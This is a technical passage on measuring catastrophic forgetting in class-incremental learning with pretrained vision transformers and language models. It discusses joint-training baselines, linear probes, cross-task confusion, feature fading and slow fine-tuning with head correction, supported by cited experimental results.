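A weak head can make freezing appear to reduce accuracy much more than it does. Momeni and Liu also classified text requests into 150 kinds with a frozen language model. Accuracy was 83.60% with class averages, 93.71% with Gaussians that shared a covariance, and 96.62% with an ensemble of the higher-dimensional version. Joint fine-tuning reached 95.33%, so freezing would appear to lose nearly 12 points with the simplest head and nothing with the best one.

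The head must also learn all the classes together. Zhang and colleagues froze a ViT-B/16 and trained the head on CIFAR-100 one task at a time, which reached 63.75% accuracy, compared with 93.22% for joint training of the whole model. Rebalancing the head afterwards with stored class statistics raised accuracy to 75.64% without changing the backbone, so the head accounted for at least 12 points of the 29-point gap.

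### A randomly initialised network

The survey by Wang and colleagues defines intransigence by comparison with a randomly initialised reference model trained jointly on all the data so far. This makes sense for a model that also started from random weights. For a pretrained model, as with forward transfer, the standard is far too low because the reference model must learn even edges and textures from the task data.

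Sun and colleagues' continually trained ViT-B/16 averaged 59.0%, so the network they reset before each task must have averaged about 69% or 74%, depending on whether the 14.9% gap between the two is relative or in percentage points. The reset network had only five classes to choose from, whereas Zhang and colleagues' pretrained ViT-B/16 reached 93.22% among a hundred. A pretrained model could lose much of its ability to learn and still beat a reference as weak as the reset network. Its intransigence would then be negative, and the damage would go unnoticed.

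### The benefit of seeing the data together

A third possible component of the gap to joint training is the benefit of seeing the data together, which Hess and colleagues demonstrated on handwritten digits. To measure it on ordinary images, they divided each dataset's training images at random into four chunks, each with the same mix of classes, and compared four baselines:

- **Naive sequential:** one model trains on each chunk in turn, without the earlier chunks.
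- **Ensemble:** the combined features of the sequential model's saved backbones, one per chunk, as in the digit experiment.
- **Incremental joint:** one model keeps its weights from stage to stage and trains on all the chunks so far.
- **Offline joint:** one model trains on all four chunks from the start.

After each stage, they froze the backbone and fitted a linear probe on the training data from all four chunks. The scores therefore measure only feature quality and exclude errors from a head trained on the chunks one at a time, so forgetting measured this way is not comparable with backward transfer computed from an accuracy matrix.

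The ensemble's lead over naive training measures forgetting, because the saved copies keep everything the backbone ever learned. Hess and colleagues measure plasticity loss by the lead of offline joint training over incremental joint training. They call the gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training the co-observation effect. Both were trained in stages and neither has lost old knowledge, but only the joint model trained on the chunks together.

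They trained an 18-layer residual network with labels on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They also used two methods that need no labels on ImageNet-100. Barlow Twins, used with the same residual network, trains it to produce matching features for two altered versions of an image. I-JEPA, used with a ViT-B/16, trains it to predict the features of hidden image regions from the visible ones. After the last chunk, the gaps in points were:

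| Network, training and dataset | Forgetting | Seeing data together | Plasticity loss | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, labels, CIFAR-100 | 5.75 | 3.90 | 0.89 | 10.54 |
| ResNet-18, labels, ImageNet-100 | 2.28 | 2.20 | 0.93 | 5.41 |
| ResNet-18, Barlow Twins, ImageNet-100 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.92 | 7.17 |
| ViT-B/16, I-JEPA, ImageNet-100 | 5.99 | 2.82 | 6.71 | 15.52 |

On CIFAR-100, an analyst who blamed the whole gap on forgetting would overstate it by almost a factor of two.

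The plasticity figures are the least reliable. Hess and colleagues gave every model the same total number of training steps, which on CIFAR-100 was 9,750 per chunk, or 39,000 in all. The offline model trained on all the images throughout the 39,000 steps, but the incremental joint model saw the last chunk only during the final 9,750. This shorter exposure may explain part of its deficit. The CIFAR-100 figure of 0.89 points is also only about 1.4 times its standard error. The ViT figure of 6.71 points is much larger than the noise, but that network learned all its features from scratch, without labels.

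Hess and colleagues attribute the co-observation effect to the tendency of neural networks to fit data with the simplest features that work. A feature that would help across all four chunks may be unnecessary for each chunk alone, so a network trained on one chunk at a time never learns it. Perfect retention cannot preserve a feature the network never learned, and perfect plasticity does not help because simple features are also enough for the next chunk. Joint training favours features that work on all the chunks at once.

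One objection is that the ensemble has four times as many features as a single ideal learner, which could affect the gap. Hess and colleagues therefore also compressed the features to the original number. On CIFAR-100, this lowered accuracy from 70.39% to 70.25%. For I-JEPA, it lowered accuracy by a point, which would widen the co-observation gap from 2.82 to 3.81 points.

A more serious problem is that the saved copies come from a model that was forgetting as it trained. An ideal learner would have kept its early features and could have used them to learn later chunks better. To check whether this mattered, they built a second ensemble from models trained with distillation, which penalises departures from the previous model's outputs. This ensemble did no better than the first with labels and only slightly better with Barlow Twins. The gap also remained when they cut ImageNet-100 into 8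 or 12 chunks. As further support, they found that replay with 30% of each earlier chunk stored reached 81.27% accuracy on ImageNet-100 with labels, compared with 80.55% for the ensemble, which had forgotten nothing.

These results are a weak guide to the size of the effect in a pretrained ViT that learns new classes, because every network started from random weights and every chunk contained all the classes. The effect could be larger when each task brings new classes, because the network must then learn features that separate classes from different tasks without ever training on those classes together. Pretraining should make it smaller. Hess and colleagues point out that a frozen backbone avoids the problem, and they expect forgetting to outweigh it when fine-tuning changes the backbone only slightly. They think forgetting often remains the most striking loss in applications with pretrained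 models. In the running example, the head accounted for most of the gap that remained after slow fine-tuning, so any co-observation effect could only be small.

### A minimum set of reference runs

For a pretrained ViT, an analyst needs at least three references:

- Joint training from the checkpoint on all the data so far, to measure the full learning gap. If a run at every stage is too expensive, runs at an early, a middle and the last task give a rough picture.
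- A fresh copy of the checkpoint trained on the new task alone with the same method, to measure the net effect of earlier tasks on learning. Both models should choose among the new task's classes only.
- A frozen backbone with a strong head fitted on all the data so far, to check whether training the backbone helped.

If the fresh copy learns clearly better than the model, it is worth adding joint training that continues from stage to stage, to test whether the deficit persists when old data are available. The ensemble of saved backbones is useful when a large gap to joint training remains unexplained.

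The model trained jointly on all 100 classes should get as many training steps as the sequential model gets across all its tasks. In the running example, each ten-class task has 5,000 images, so 20 passes in batches of 128 take about 780 steps, and all ten tasks take about 7,800. Giving the joint model 7,800 steps means that both models train on each image 20 times. With only 780 steps, the joint model would train on each image twice.

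Each run also needs its own learning-rate search. In the running example, the rate that badly damaged sequential fine-tuning hardly affected joint training, so using it for both would greatly exaggerate the gap between them. Intransigence is also sensitive to the learning rate. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Aguilar and colleagues, raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.1 increased intransigence from −1.55 to 13.92 points.

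The model and its reference must start from the same checkpoint and classify among the same classes. With a checkpoint pretrained without labels, Zhang and colleagues got 81.47% from slow sequential fine-tuning and 89.11% from joint training, a gap of 7.6 points. If the reference were instead joint training from their label-trained checkpoint, which reached 93.22%, the gap would be 11.8 points, and the extra 4.1 would come from the difference in checkpoints rather than from learning in sequence.

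The comparison should cover several class orders, because shuffling changes which classes make up task 6 and which ones the model has already learned. The model and the reference should use the same orders, and the analyst should subtract their scores within each order before averaging, so that differences in class difficulty cancel out. A single run can be far from typical. At the single learning rate, Zhang and colleagues' results varied by ±13.8 points between runs, more than most of the gaps an analyst would be trying to explain.

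## Finding where accuracy on old classes is lost

Suppose accuracy on task 3 falls from 93% when the model learns it to 66% at the end of the sequence. In the accuracy matrix, all 27 points count as forgetting. Later training may have damaged the features that distinguish the task's classes, or it may have left those features intact and changed the head, so that the model now assigns images of old classes to newer ones. An analyst can separate these cases by scoring saved copies of the model on one task's classes at a time and by fitting a new head to their frozen features.

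### Restricting the scores to the task's own classes

Let m(t,i) be the accuracy on task i after training through task t when predictions are limited to the classes of task i. Measuring it needs no extra training, because it uses the same class scores as a(t,i) and ignores the scores for all other classes.

The restricted accuracy is never lower than the ordinary one, because a class that outscores all others also outscores the other classes of its own task. The difference m(t,i) − a(t,i) measures the accuracy lost to cross-task confusion, the share of images whose correct class outscores the rest of its task but scores below a class from another task.

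For any stage t,

a(t,i) = m(t,i) − [m(t,i) − a(t,i)]

Writing this once for t = i and once for t = T, and subtracting, gives

a(i,i) − a(T,i) = [m(i,i) − m(T,i)] + [(m(T,i) − a(T,i)) − (m(i,i) − a(i,i))]

The first bracket is the accuracy lost within the task, and the second is the growth in cross-task confusion. Suppose m falls from 97% to 94% in the example while a falls from 93% to 66%. Confusion then grows from 4 points to 28, so the 27-point drop in a consists of 3 points lost within the task and 24 from added confusion. The model still tells the classes of task 3 apart almost as well as before, and nearly nine-tenths of the drop comes from mistaking them for classes of other tasks.

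Real splits can be even more lopsided. In the digit experiment of Buzzega and colleagues, confusion accounted for 94.12 of the 99.10 points lost.

A high m(T,i) does not prove that the features are good enough to tell all the classes apart. *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (Soutif-Cormerais, Masana et al., 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which colour separates the two classes within each task, but only shape separates the classes of one task from those of the other. A network that learns the tasks in turn can succeed on both using colour alone. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu et al., 2020) calls the resulting failure inter-task confusion and lists it among the causes of forgetting, although it can happen without anything being overwritten.

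### Subtracting the fall that joint training also shows

Joint training shows how much confusion unavoidably grows as classes are added. Suppose a joint model trained on tasks 1–3 scores 95% on task 3, a joint model trained on all ten tasks scores 91%, and both score 97% when restricted to task 3's own classes. Joint accuracy falls by 4 points, all from confusion with other tasks' classes. Subtracting those 4 points from the sequential model's drop leaves 3 points of loss within the task and 20 points of excess confusion.

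The sequential model was 2 points behind (95 − 93) when it learned task 3. Adding the corrected drop of 23 points to this learning gap gives its final gap of 25 points (91 − 66).

If a joint run at each stage takes too much compute, the analyst can score the final joint model twice, first with only the classes of tasks 1–3 allowed and then with all 100. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of having more classes to choose from, but not the effect of training on more data, which can raise accuracy. When Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues trained a network with all the old data kept, its accuracy on earlier groups of classes rose as training went on. Where a joint model's restricted accuracy rises like this, the corrected loss within the task is larger than the raw one.

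With a frozen backbone and class averages, any fall in a comes from added classes, because the features and averages never change and m(T,i) therefore equals m(i,i). In *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models*, Momeni, Mazumder and Liu treat forgetting and the separation of classes from different tasks as two problems, and argue that class statistics on a frozen model avoid both. The method does avoid forgetting, but it solves the separation problem only in the sense that learning classes in sequence makes them no harder to separate than learning them all at once. Classes with overlapping features are still hard to separate.

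Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues removed the effect of added classes in another way. Their cumulative accuracy covers the test images of tasks 1 to k and allows only the classes of those tasks as answers, however many tasks the model has learned since. Cumulative forgetting is the drop from its best value. They trained a 32-layer residual network from random weights on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with a replay store that grew with each task:

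| Stored images per class | Ordinary forgetting (points) | Cumulative forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 69.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 56.0 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 0.4 |

Their figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that forgetting is not the main cause of low accuracy in class-incremental learning. Cumulative accuracy excludes newer classes from the possible answers, so it leaves out all confusion between old and newer classes, including the part that joint training would avoid. With five stored images per class, cumulative forgetting was only 1.6 points, yet final accuracy was 19.1%, compared with 66.8% when all the data was kept.

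### Task identification and within-task prediction

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, put the same distinction in terms of probabilities. If class j belongs to task k, then

P(class j) = P(class j, given task k) × P(task k)

The first factor is within-task prediction and the second is task identification. Both can be computed from an ordinary head, because the probability of a task is the sum of the probabilities of its classes. If the model gives the correct task a probability of 0.7, and the correct class a probability of 0.9 within that task, the correct class has an overall probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

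Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so the two losses add up to the total loss. Here the total is about 0.46, which differs slightly from 0.11 + 0.36 because of rounding. Kim, Xiao and colleagues prove that the total is small if and only if both losses are small. A model therefore cannot make up for poor task identification by classifying very well within each task.

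Accuracy can be written as a product, but not as a sum of this kind. In the example, the 66% accuracy on task 3 is 94% × 0.70. The model picks the correct class from among task 3's classes for 94% of images, and for 70% of those, that class also scores higher than every class from the other tasks. The second share was 96% when the model learned the task.

Kim, Xiao and colleagues show that identifying an image's task well is equivalent, up to a bound, to having a good detector for each task that accepts the task's own images and rejects all others. If each of T detectors has a loss of δ on an image, their bound on the task-identification loss comes to T(e^δ − 1). With δ = 0.05, this is 0.51 for ten tasks and 5.1 for a hundred. These are worst cases, but small errors in many detectors can add up. In class-incremental learning, the detectors for early tasks must also reject images from classes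 that were not yet in the data when the model learned those tasks.

The theory applies to any finished model, however it was trained, so it does not distinguish failures of task identification in the head from those in the backbone. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues tested part of this by training two versions of their network. They trained the first with a loss that compared all classes seen so far. For the second, they trained the backbone with a loss that compared classes only within the same task, then tuned the head on all the classes using a balanced set of stored images.

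With 20 stored images per class, the first version reached 40.55% and the second 34.8%. With all the data stored, they reached 66.8% and 56.6%. Learning to compare classes across tasks therefore added about 6 to 10 points. Storing all the data raised the second version's accuracy by 22 points, although its backbone never learned to compare classes from different tasks. Its task identification improved along with its accuracy within tasks, so better features for separating a task's own classes probably also help to identify the task. The two terms in the identity for a(i,i) − a(T,i) may therefore share a cause.

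### How the head comes to favour recent classes

The head's bias towards recent classes follows from the way it trains. For one training image x, cross-entropy changes the weight vector of class k by

−η [p(k) − y(k)] φ(x)

where η is the learning rate, p(k) is the probability the model gives to class k, and y(k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Without replay, no image in task 7 has an old class as its label. Every update therefore subtracts a little of φ(x) from the weight vectors of the old classes, while the new classes also receive additions. Since photographs of different things have partly similar features, the subtraction lowers the scores of old classes on old images too.

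Replay reduces the imbalance but does not remove it when the model has 20 stored images of each old class and hundreds of each new one. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues note that newer classes tend to have larger weights and biases. Comparing the lengths of the weight vectors can reveal this.

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, calculate how much damage the head does when the backbone is frozen. They assume a squared-error loss, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For an old image x, training on the new task changes the class scores by

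Δf(x) = k(x) (K + λI)⁻¹ (Y − F)

Here k(x) is the row of dot products between the features of x and those of each new training image, and K is the matrix of these dot products between pairs of new images. Y − F is the targets minus the scores before training, and λ is the strength of the penalty on changing the weights. Every term in the formula is available before training on the new task begins.

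With a single new image and no penalty, the formula reduces to Δf(x) = s(y − f), where s is the dot product of the two images' features divided by the new image's dot product with itself. Suppose s is 0.7. Before training, the old image scores 0.8 for its correct class and 0 for the new class, and the new image scores 0.5 and 0 for the same two classes. Fitting the new image changes its scores by −0.5 and +1. The old image's scores change by 0.7 times as much, to 0.45 and 0.7, so the model now assigns it to the new class even though no features have changed.

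Hidekel and Raviv tested the prediction on frozen ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 backbones and found that the scores shifted in almost exactly the predicted direction. The calculation is consistent with the poor performance of the head that Wang and colleagues trained step by step on frozen features.

A network whose weights are protected may still be unable to tell which task an image belongs to. Hidekel and Raviv trained a small network on handwritten digits split into five two-class tasks. Its final accuracy was 19.7% with no protection and 19.8% with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Assigning every image to one of the two newest digits would score about 20%. Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which instead penalises changes in the network's outputs, reached 80.3%.

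Tabulating the true task of each misclassified image against the predicted task can help distinguish a biased head from missing features. If most of the 24 points of added confusion come from images assigned to the last task or two, the head is the likely cause. If cats from task 1 are misclassified as foxes from task 5 and leopards from task 8, the features may not separate these animals well enough. This pattern is only suggestive, because a biased head also confuses similar-looking classes first, so a firmer answer requires replacing the head.

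### Linear probes and their early results

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) defined representation forgetting as the drop in linear-probe accuracy on a task between just after the network learns it and a later point. A linear probe is a new head trained on the frozen backbone. To show how this differs from ordinary forgetting, they described a network whose features have been reordered. The old heads apply their weights to the wrong features, so accuracy collapses, but a new head recovers all of it.

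Davari and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet and then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers. In most tests, the model was told which task each image belonged to. Under plain fine-tuning, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell heavily, but probe accuracy fell much less and could rival that of methods designed to prevent forgetting. EWC with a strong penalty preserved ImageNet performance best, but it reached only 38.3% on birds right after training on them, compared with 54.5% for plain fine-tuning. They concluded that in many common cases the features undergo minimal forgetting and lose no critical information about the task.

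Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, disputed this. A probe often does well on a task before the backbone has trained on it, because earlier tasks have already taught the backbone useful features. They therefore divide the later loss by the gain from training on the task:

relative forgetting = [r(i,i) − r(T,i)] / [r(i,i) − r(i−1,i)]

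where r is the accuracy of either the trained head or the probe. In a constructed case, the trained head scores 20% before training on a task, 90% after it and 25% at the end, and so loses 65 of the 70 points it gained. A probe that scores 70%, 86% and 71% loses only 15 points, but these are 15 of the 16 it gained. The two have forgotten 93% and 94% of what training on the task added.

In one set of experiments, an 18-layer residual network started from random weights and learned 19 five-class tasks from MiniImageNet, a 100-class collection of small photographs. On all but the first few tasks, the probe lost nearly all of its gain, about the same share as the trained head.

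Probe accuracy seemed to be retained better on the early tasks. To find out why, a second network was trained on the same sequence with one task left out. Just after task 1, the network that had trained on it led by 23.4 points in probe accuracy on that task, but by the end of the sequence it led by only 0.1 points. For task 6, the lead shrank from 13.2 points to 1.0 (standard error 1.0). The information that the features still held about a task at the end was therefore mostly information that the other tasks could supply.

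The lost features were also useful for learning new tasks. On a further task that the network never trained on, probe accuracy after the sequence was 24.9 points above that of a random network. With the combined features of copies saved after every task, it was 36.5 points above the random network. Forgetting can therefore lower accuracy on later tasks even if the network is no harder to train.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues repeated the probe measurements with an ImageNet-pretrained residual network. Its features suited the tasks well at first because MiniImageNet closely resembles ImageNet, but sequential training soon made them less general. They changed only the starting weights in their usual set-up, so the updates may have been too fast for a pretrained model, as in the early ViT baselines.

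Both papers are right, but they measure different quantities. The absolute drop in probe accuracy shows how many points of lost accuracy come from damaged features, while the relative drop shows whether anything specific to the task survived. If fine-tuning a pretrained ViT on task 3 raises probe accuracy from 93% to 95% and later training returns it to 93%, relative forgetting is 100%, but damaged features explain only 2 points of the lost accuracy.

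### Three measurements of the same language models

In a 2026 study of language models, Kim and colleagues compared the trained head and the probe with a measure that doesn't require fitting a classifier. They clustered the features, matched the clusters to the true labels and scored the match. The experiments covered seven text datasets and ten pretrained models, with training sequences of 5 to 15 tasks.

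The three measurements showed quite different amounts of forgetting. Under plain sequential fine-tuning of text-generating models, average backward transfer was −86.7 points when measured with the trained head. In the text-encoding models, backward transfer measured with the probe stayed near zero for most methods, and the cluster-based values fell between those of the head and the probe. The features had changed, but far less than the output accuracy suggested.

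Kim and colleagues also correlated backward transfer with the gain from training on a task:

| Score | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained head | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.43 |
| Linear probe | −0.19 | −0.62 to 0.65 |
| Clustering of features | −0.74 | −0.93 to −0.43 |

On the clustering measure, models that kept more of the old structure tended to gain less from new tasks. The two quantities share a term that creates some negative correlation in all three rows, so the differences between rows are better evidence than the negative sign. Noise in the clustering could strengthen this built-in correlation. However, a score based on nearest class averages, which needs no clustering, also gave a correlation of −0.87 across 27 further combinations of model, dataset and method.

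Low-rank updates showed the same trade-off. On a dataset of banking requests, they lost less feature separability than full fine-tuning (1.91 points versus 3.71) but also gained less from new tasks (2.70 points versus 6.06). The trained head's accuracy did not reveal this difference because it fell by more than 82 points with both methods.

Kim and colleagues measured how much accuracy a better head could recover by freezing the backbone after the whole sequence and retraining only the output layer. This raised plain fine-tuning from 11.07% to 74.73%, closing 74.6% of the gap to joint training, which reached 96.38%. For three methods that used replay or distillation, it closed 96–99% of the gap. The gap that remained for plain fine-tuning after this retraining depended heavily on the data. It was almost zero on one set of relation-labelling tasks and about 44 points on another.

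These recovery figures are optimistic because the output layer adapted to each task just before being tested on it. A more realistic version used about one stored example per class and retrained the output layer once per checkpoint. It raised final accuracy by an average of 23.8 points across four combinations of dataset and method.

The percentages may not hold for images, but in Zhang and colleagues' ViT, a new head also closed most of the gap that remained after slow fine-tuning.

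### What a probe can hide

A probe trains on old data that the learner no longer has. In the running example, a probe over all 100 classes uses 50,000 labelled images, but a learner without replay has only the newest 5,000 at task 10. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the information is still in the features, but not that the deployed model can use it or that a head fitted with a few stored images would recover it.

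Kim and colleagues also point out that a probe cannot distinguish features that stayed in place from features that moved but remain decodable. If later training rotates all the features together, the probe learns new weights and scores the same as before, while the old head fails. The probe can also compensate for features that have become weaker or less clearly separated. A nearest-average classifier is less able to do so, so a fall in its accuracy while the probe's accuracy stays level suggests that the features have changed in one of these ways.

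A probe fitted only on task 3 is the counterpart of m(T,3) and doesn't measure confusion with other tasks. For class-incremental learning, the probe should cover all the classes. This is possible even at an early stage, because fitting the probe requires labelled images but the backbone need not have trained on them. If the probes after task 3 and task 10 both cover all 100 classes, any difference in their accuracy can't be due to added classes.

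In the example, suppose an all-class probe on the final sequential backbone scores 88% on task 3, and one on the joint model's backbone scores 91%, the same as the joint model's own head. Of the 25-point final gap, 22 points are then recoverable with a new head and 3 reflect poorer features. Together, the two tests narrow down the fault as follows, with "high" meaning close to the joint model's result:

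| Restricted accuracy of the trained head | All-class probe | Likely source of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The head confuses tasks that the features still separate |
| High | Low | The features separate classes within the task but not across tasks |
| Low | High | The head misreads the features even within the task |
| Low | Low | The features for the task are damaged or were never good enough |

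A low probe score alone does not prove forgetting, because the co-observation effect can also lower it. The analyst needs the earlier probe to check whether the score was ever higher. Hess and colleagues found in 2026 that distillation raised probe accuracy to about the level of their ensemble of saved copies, but not to the level of incremental joint training.

### Features that fade and features that the head misreads

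Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, looked for the changes inside the network that make a feature unreadable. They use "feature" in a narrower sense, for a single pattern such as a colour or a curve, which a layer represents as a direction in its space of activations. The vector v(i) gives the direction and strength of feature i. Training can rotate or rescale this vector, with three possible effects:

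- **Fading:** the vector becomes shorter, so the signal is weaker.
- **Overlap:** the vector turns towards those of other features, so their signals mix.
- **Readout misalignment:** the feature is still clear, but later layers or the head look for it in the old direction or at the old strength.

Fading and overlap reduce what they call the feature's capacity:

C(i) = [v(i) · v(i)]² / Σ [v(i) · v(j)]²

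where the sum runs over all features j, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of length 1 with a dot product of 0.6 have a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.36) = 0.74 each. If the first fades to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.09) = 0.41, and later layers cannot restore what is lost. If only the readout is out of line, a new head can in principle repair the damage.

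A small simulated model showed both kinds of loss. When successive tasks used the same features in the same way, accuracy on old tasks fell by 21% of its original value, but probe accuracy hardly fell. The features had grown stronger during training, and the old readouts were set for weaker signals. When the tasks used the same features in opposite ways, probe accuracy fell by 16% even though the features had grown stronger, probably because training had rearranged them in a way that interfered with the old task. Forgetting was worst when the new task activated old features that were of no use to it, since training then did nothing to preserve them.

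Masip and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer from random weights on CIFAR-10, in five tasks of two classes with a separate head for each task. To follow individual features, they used a crosscoder, a network that learns a shared list of features for the five saved models and a separate vector for each feature in each model. As the transformer trained on later tasks, the important features of earlier tasks became weaker in the last layer, while overlap changed little.

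One test built new heads from the features' current vectors, weighted by their original importance, to check whether the old heads were only reading in the wrong direction. Accuracy recovered on task 1 but only slightly on the other tasks, so fading of the features was the main cause of the loss in this experiment.

In the class-incremental version, the features weakened less sharply and overlap mattered more. The analysis of shared heads suggests one way the head can contribute to such changes. When a new image partly resembles an old class, training lowers the old class's score by changing the backbone as well as the head, which pushes the image's features away from that class's weight vector. This effect is strongest while the model still confuses new images with old classes, so some of the confusion that starts in the head may eventually damage the features.

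Masip and colleagues call the transformer results preliminary, and they have not tested how much the results depend on the particular crosscoder they used. Their network had six blocks and 128 numbers per token, while ViT-B/16 has twelve blocks and 768 numbers per token. Their network also started without pretrained features. The experiment is evidence that fading, overlap and misalignment can occur in a vision transformer, but it is weaker evidence about which of them dominates in a pretrained one.

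## Forgetting when shared weights keep being updated

When a pretrained ViT trains on a sequence of tasks with no protection against forgetting, each task changes weights that earlier classes depend on. The effect of the learning rate on CIFAR-100 suggested that how much the model forgets depends largely on how far those weights move.

### How a step on a new task changes the old loss

Let θ stand for all the shared weights and η for the learning rate, and write g_old and g_new for the gradients of the loss on an old task and on the new one. A training step on the new task changes θ by −η g_new. For a small step, a first-order expansion gives the effect on the old task:

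L_old(θ − η g_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − η (g_old · g_new)

The old loss falls if the inner product is positive and rises if it is negative. Without replay, there are no old images from which to compute g_old, so training cannot avoid the steps that raise the old loss.

In the head, the inner product of two images' gradients is the dot product of their errors times the dot product of their features, where the error is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. Suppose an old cat image gets probabilities of 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for fox, and a new fox image gets 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for fox. The errors are (−0.2, 0.2) and (0.6, −0.6), and their dot product is −0.24. If the features have a dot product of 0.5, the inner product of the gradients is −0.12, and one step on the fox image with η = 0.1 raises the loss on the cat image by 0.012. If the features were orthogonal, the step would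 not change the cat image's scores. The same rule applies to the linear layers inside the backbone, summed over all pairs of vectors with one from each image's sequence.

At the start of a new task, the first-order term is close to zero because the model has already fitted the old task, which leaves the gradient of the old loss, g_old, very small. The early rise in the old loss therefore comes from the second-order term. If d is the change in the weights since the end of the old task, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, then the old loss rises by about ½ dᵀHd. Moving the weights ten times as far in the same direction makes this increase about a hundred times as large, as long as the approximation holds.

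Large weight updates are especially damaging to general features. The loss on ten new classes favors features that separate those ten and does nothing to preserve the others, so a backbone with a high learning rate can lose them while fitting a single task. If the backbone has a low learning rate and the head has a high one, the head probably does more of the fitting, which reduces the errors that would otherwise change the backbone.

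In a 2024 extension of their work, Zhang and colleagues describe the update as a sum of three parts: one fits the new task, one keeps old tasks stable, and one keeps the pretrained features general. They conjecture that pretraining supplies the last two implicitly and that a high learning rate makes the first outweigh them. However, they do not measure the parts separately, and plain sequential fine-tuning computes its gradient from the new task alone. Their account is therefore more a description of why staying near the pretrained weights helps than a tested mechanism.

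### Slow fine-tuning and head correction

The 2023 method SLCA (Slow Learner with Classifier Alignment) trains the backbone with a low learning rate and corrects the head. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ten-task splits of CIFAR-100 and three harder datasets: ImageNet-R (200 ImageNet classes in unusual styles or difficult photographs), CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Cars-196 (Stanford Cars).

The head correction stores no images. After each task, it records the mean and covariance of the features of every new class. Before testing, it draws 256 artificial feature vectors per class from Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances, and trains the head on all the classes together while the backbone stays fixed. During this training it also rescales each vector of class scores to a fixed length, which prevents the head from becoming overconfident.

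With a ViT-B/16 pretrained on labelled ImageNet images, final accuracy (in %) was:

| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 | Cars-196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, rate of 0.005 throughout | 41.77 | 26.95 | 40.02 | 27.57 |
| Sequential, slow backbone | 88.86 | 71.80 | 68.07 | 49.74 |
| Slow backbone and corrected head | 91.53 | 77.00 | 84.71 | 67.73 |
| Joint training | 93.22 | 79.60 | 88.00 | 80.31 |

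With a single high learning rate, the gap to joint training was about 50 points on every dataset. Lowering the backbone's learning rate closed 92% of that gap on CIFAR-100 but only 42% on Cars-196. Correcting the head added 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 17 to 18 points on the bird and car datasets, where the classes are very similar and a small bias in the head can change many predictions.

Setting the backbone's learning rate too low also reduces accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues cut the rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001, without head correction, accuracy stayed at about 89% on CIFAR-100 but fell from 49.74% to 30.66% on Cars-196. With a checkpoint pretrained without labels, a rate of 0.001 gave higher accuracy than 0.0001 on all three harder datasets, including 58.39% against 52.91% on Cars-196. Where the lower rate reduced accuracy, the backbone had probably changed too little to fit the new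 classes, so a low learning rate can act as a form of restricted updating.

None of these experiments includes learning accuracies, so the 12.6 points still missing on Cars-196 after head correction could come from classes the model learned badly or from classes it learned and then forgot. However, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear probe over all the dataset's classes after each task, and its accuracy tended to rise as the slow backbone learned more tasks. At least on average, new tasks therefore improved the features more than they damaged them.

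How far the backbone has to move also depends on the checkpoint. Checkpoints from MoCo v3 and MAE, two methods of pretraining without labels, reached similar accuracy under joint training, but the MoCo v3 model was much more accurate after slow sequential fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that its features needed much smaller changes to fit all the tasks, which is consistent with distance explaining the gap.

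The learning rate also affects how useful a method for reducing forgetting appears. EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights, scored 47.01% on CIFAR-100 at the old rate and 89.30% with a lower learning rate for the backbone. Fine-tuning at the lower rate without the penalty reached 88.86%, so EWC's advantage was less than half a point.

These results also don't depend on training the full backbone. In the 2024 extension, Zhang and colleagues trained one shared set of 0.64 million parameters on each task in turn. The set consisted of low-rank updates and the model's biases, normalisation layers and class token. With head correction, this reached 91.46% on CIFAR-100 and 73.97% on Cars-196, compared with 91.69% and 72.20% for training all 85.8 million backbone weights with the same improved loss.

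### Class statistics that no longer match the features

Head correction relies on feature means and covariances that the method recorded when it learned each class. Training on later tasks shifts the features, so these statistics gradually become inaccurate, and a head fitted to them has misplaced class boundaries. The extended version of SLCA roughly corrects for this. Training on new classes tends to shorten the feature vectors of old ones, so Zhang and colleagues divide each old mean by 1 + 0.02n, where n is the number of tasks learned since. After nine further tasks, a mean is scaled to about 85% of its original length.

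Rao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers*, estimate the shift from data. They train one shared set of low-rank updates on each task in turn and keep a copy of the backbone from before the current task. Both versions of the backbone process the new task's images, which gives pairs of old and new feature vectors. A regularised least-squares fit then finds the matrix A that best maps the old vectors to the new ones, and the method applies it to the stored statistics of every earlier class:

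μ → Aμ and Σ → AΣAᵀ

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance. The method assumes that old classes move in the same way as new ones. A second version adds a small nonlinear correction to the matrix, because the linear map left large errors.

Final accuracy with a label-trained ViT-B/16 was as follows (in %, with ten tasks per dataset):

| Dataset | Images per task | Sequential | Linear map | Slightly nonlinear map | Nonlinear map and distillation | Joint |
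|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 83.14 | 87.45 | 88.69 | 90.98 | 93.56 |
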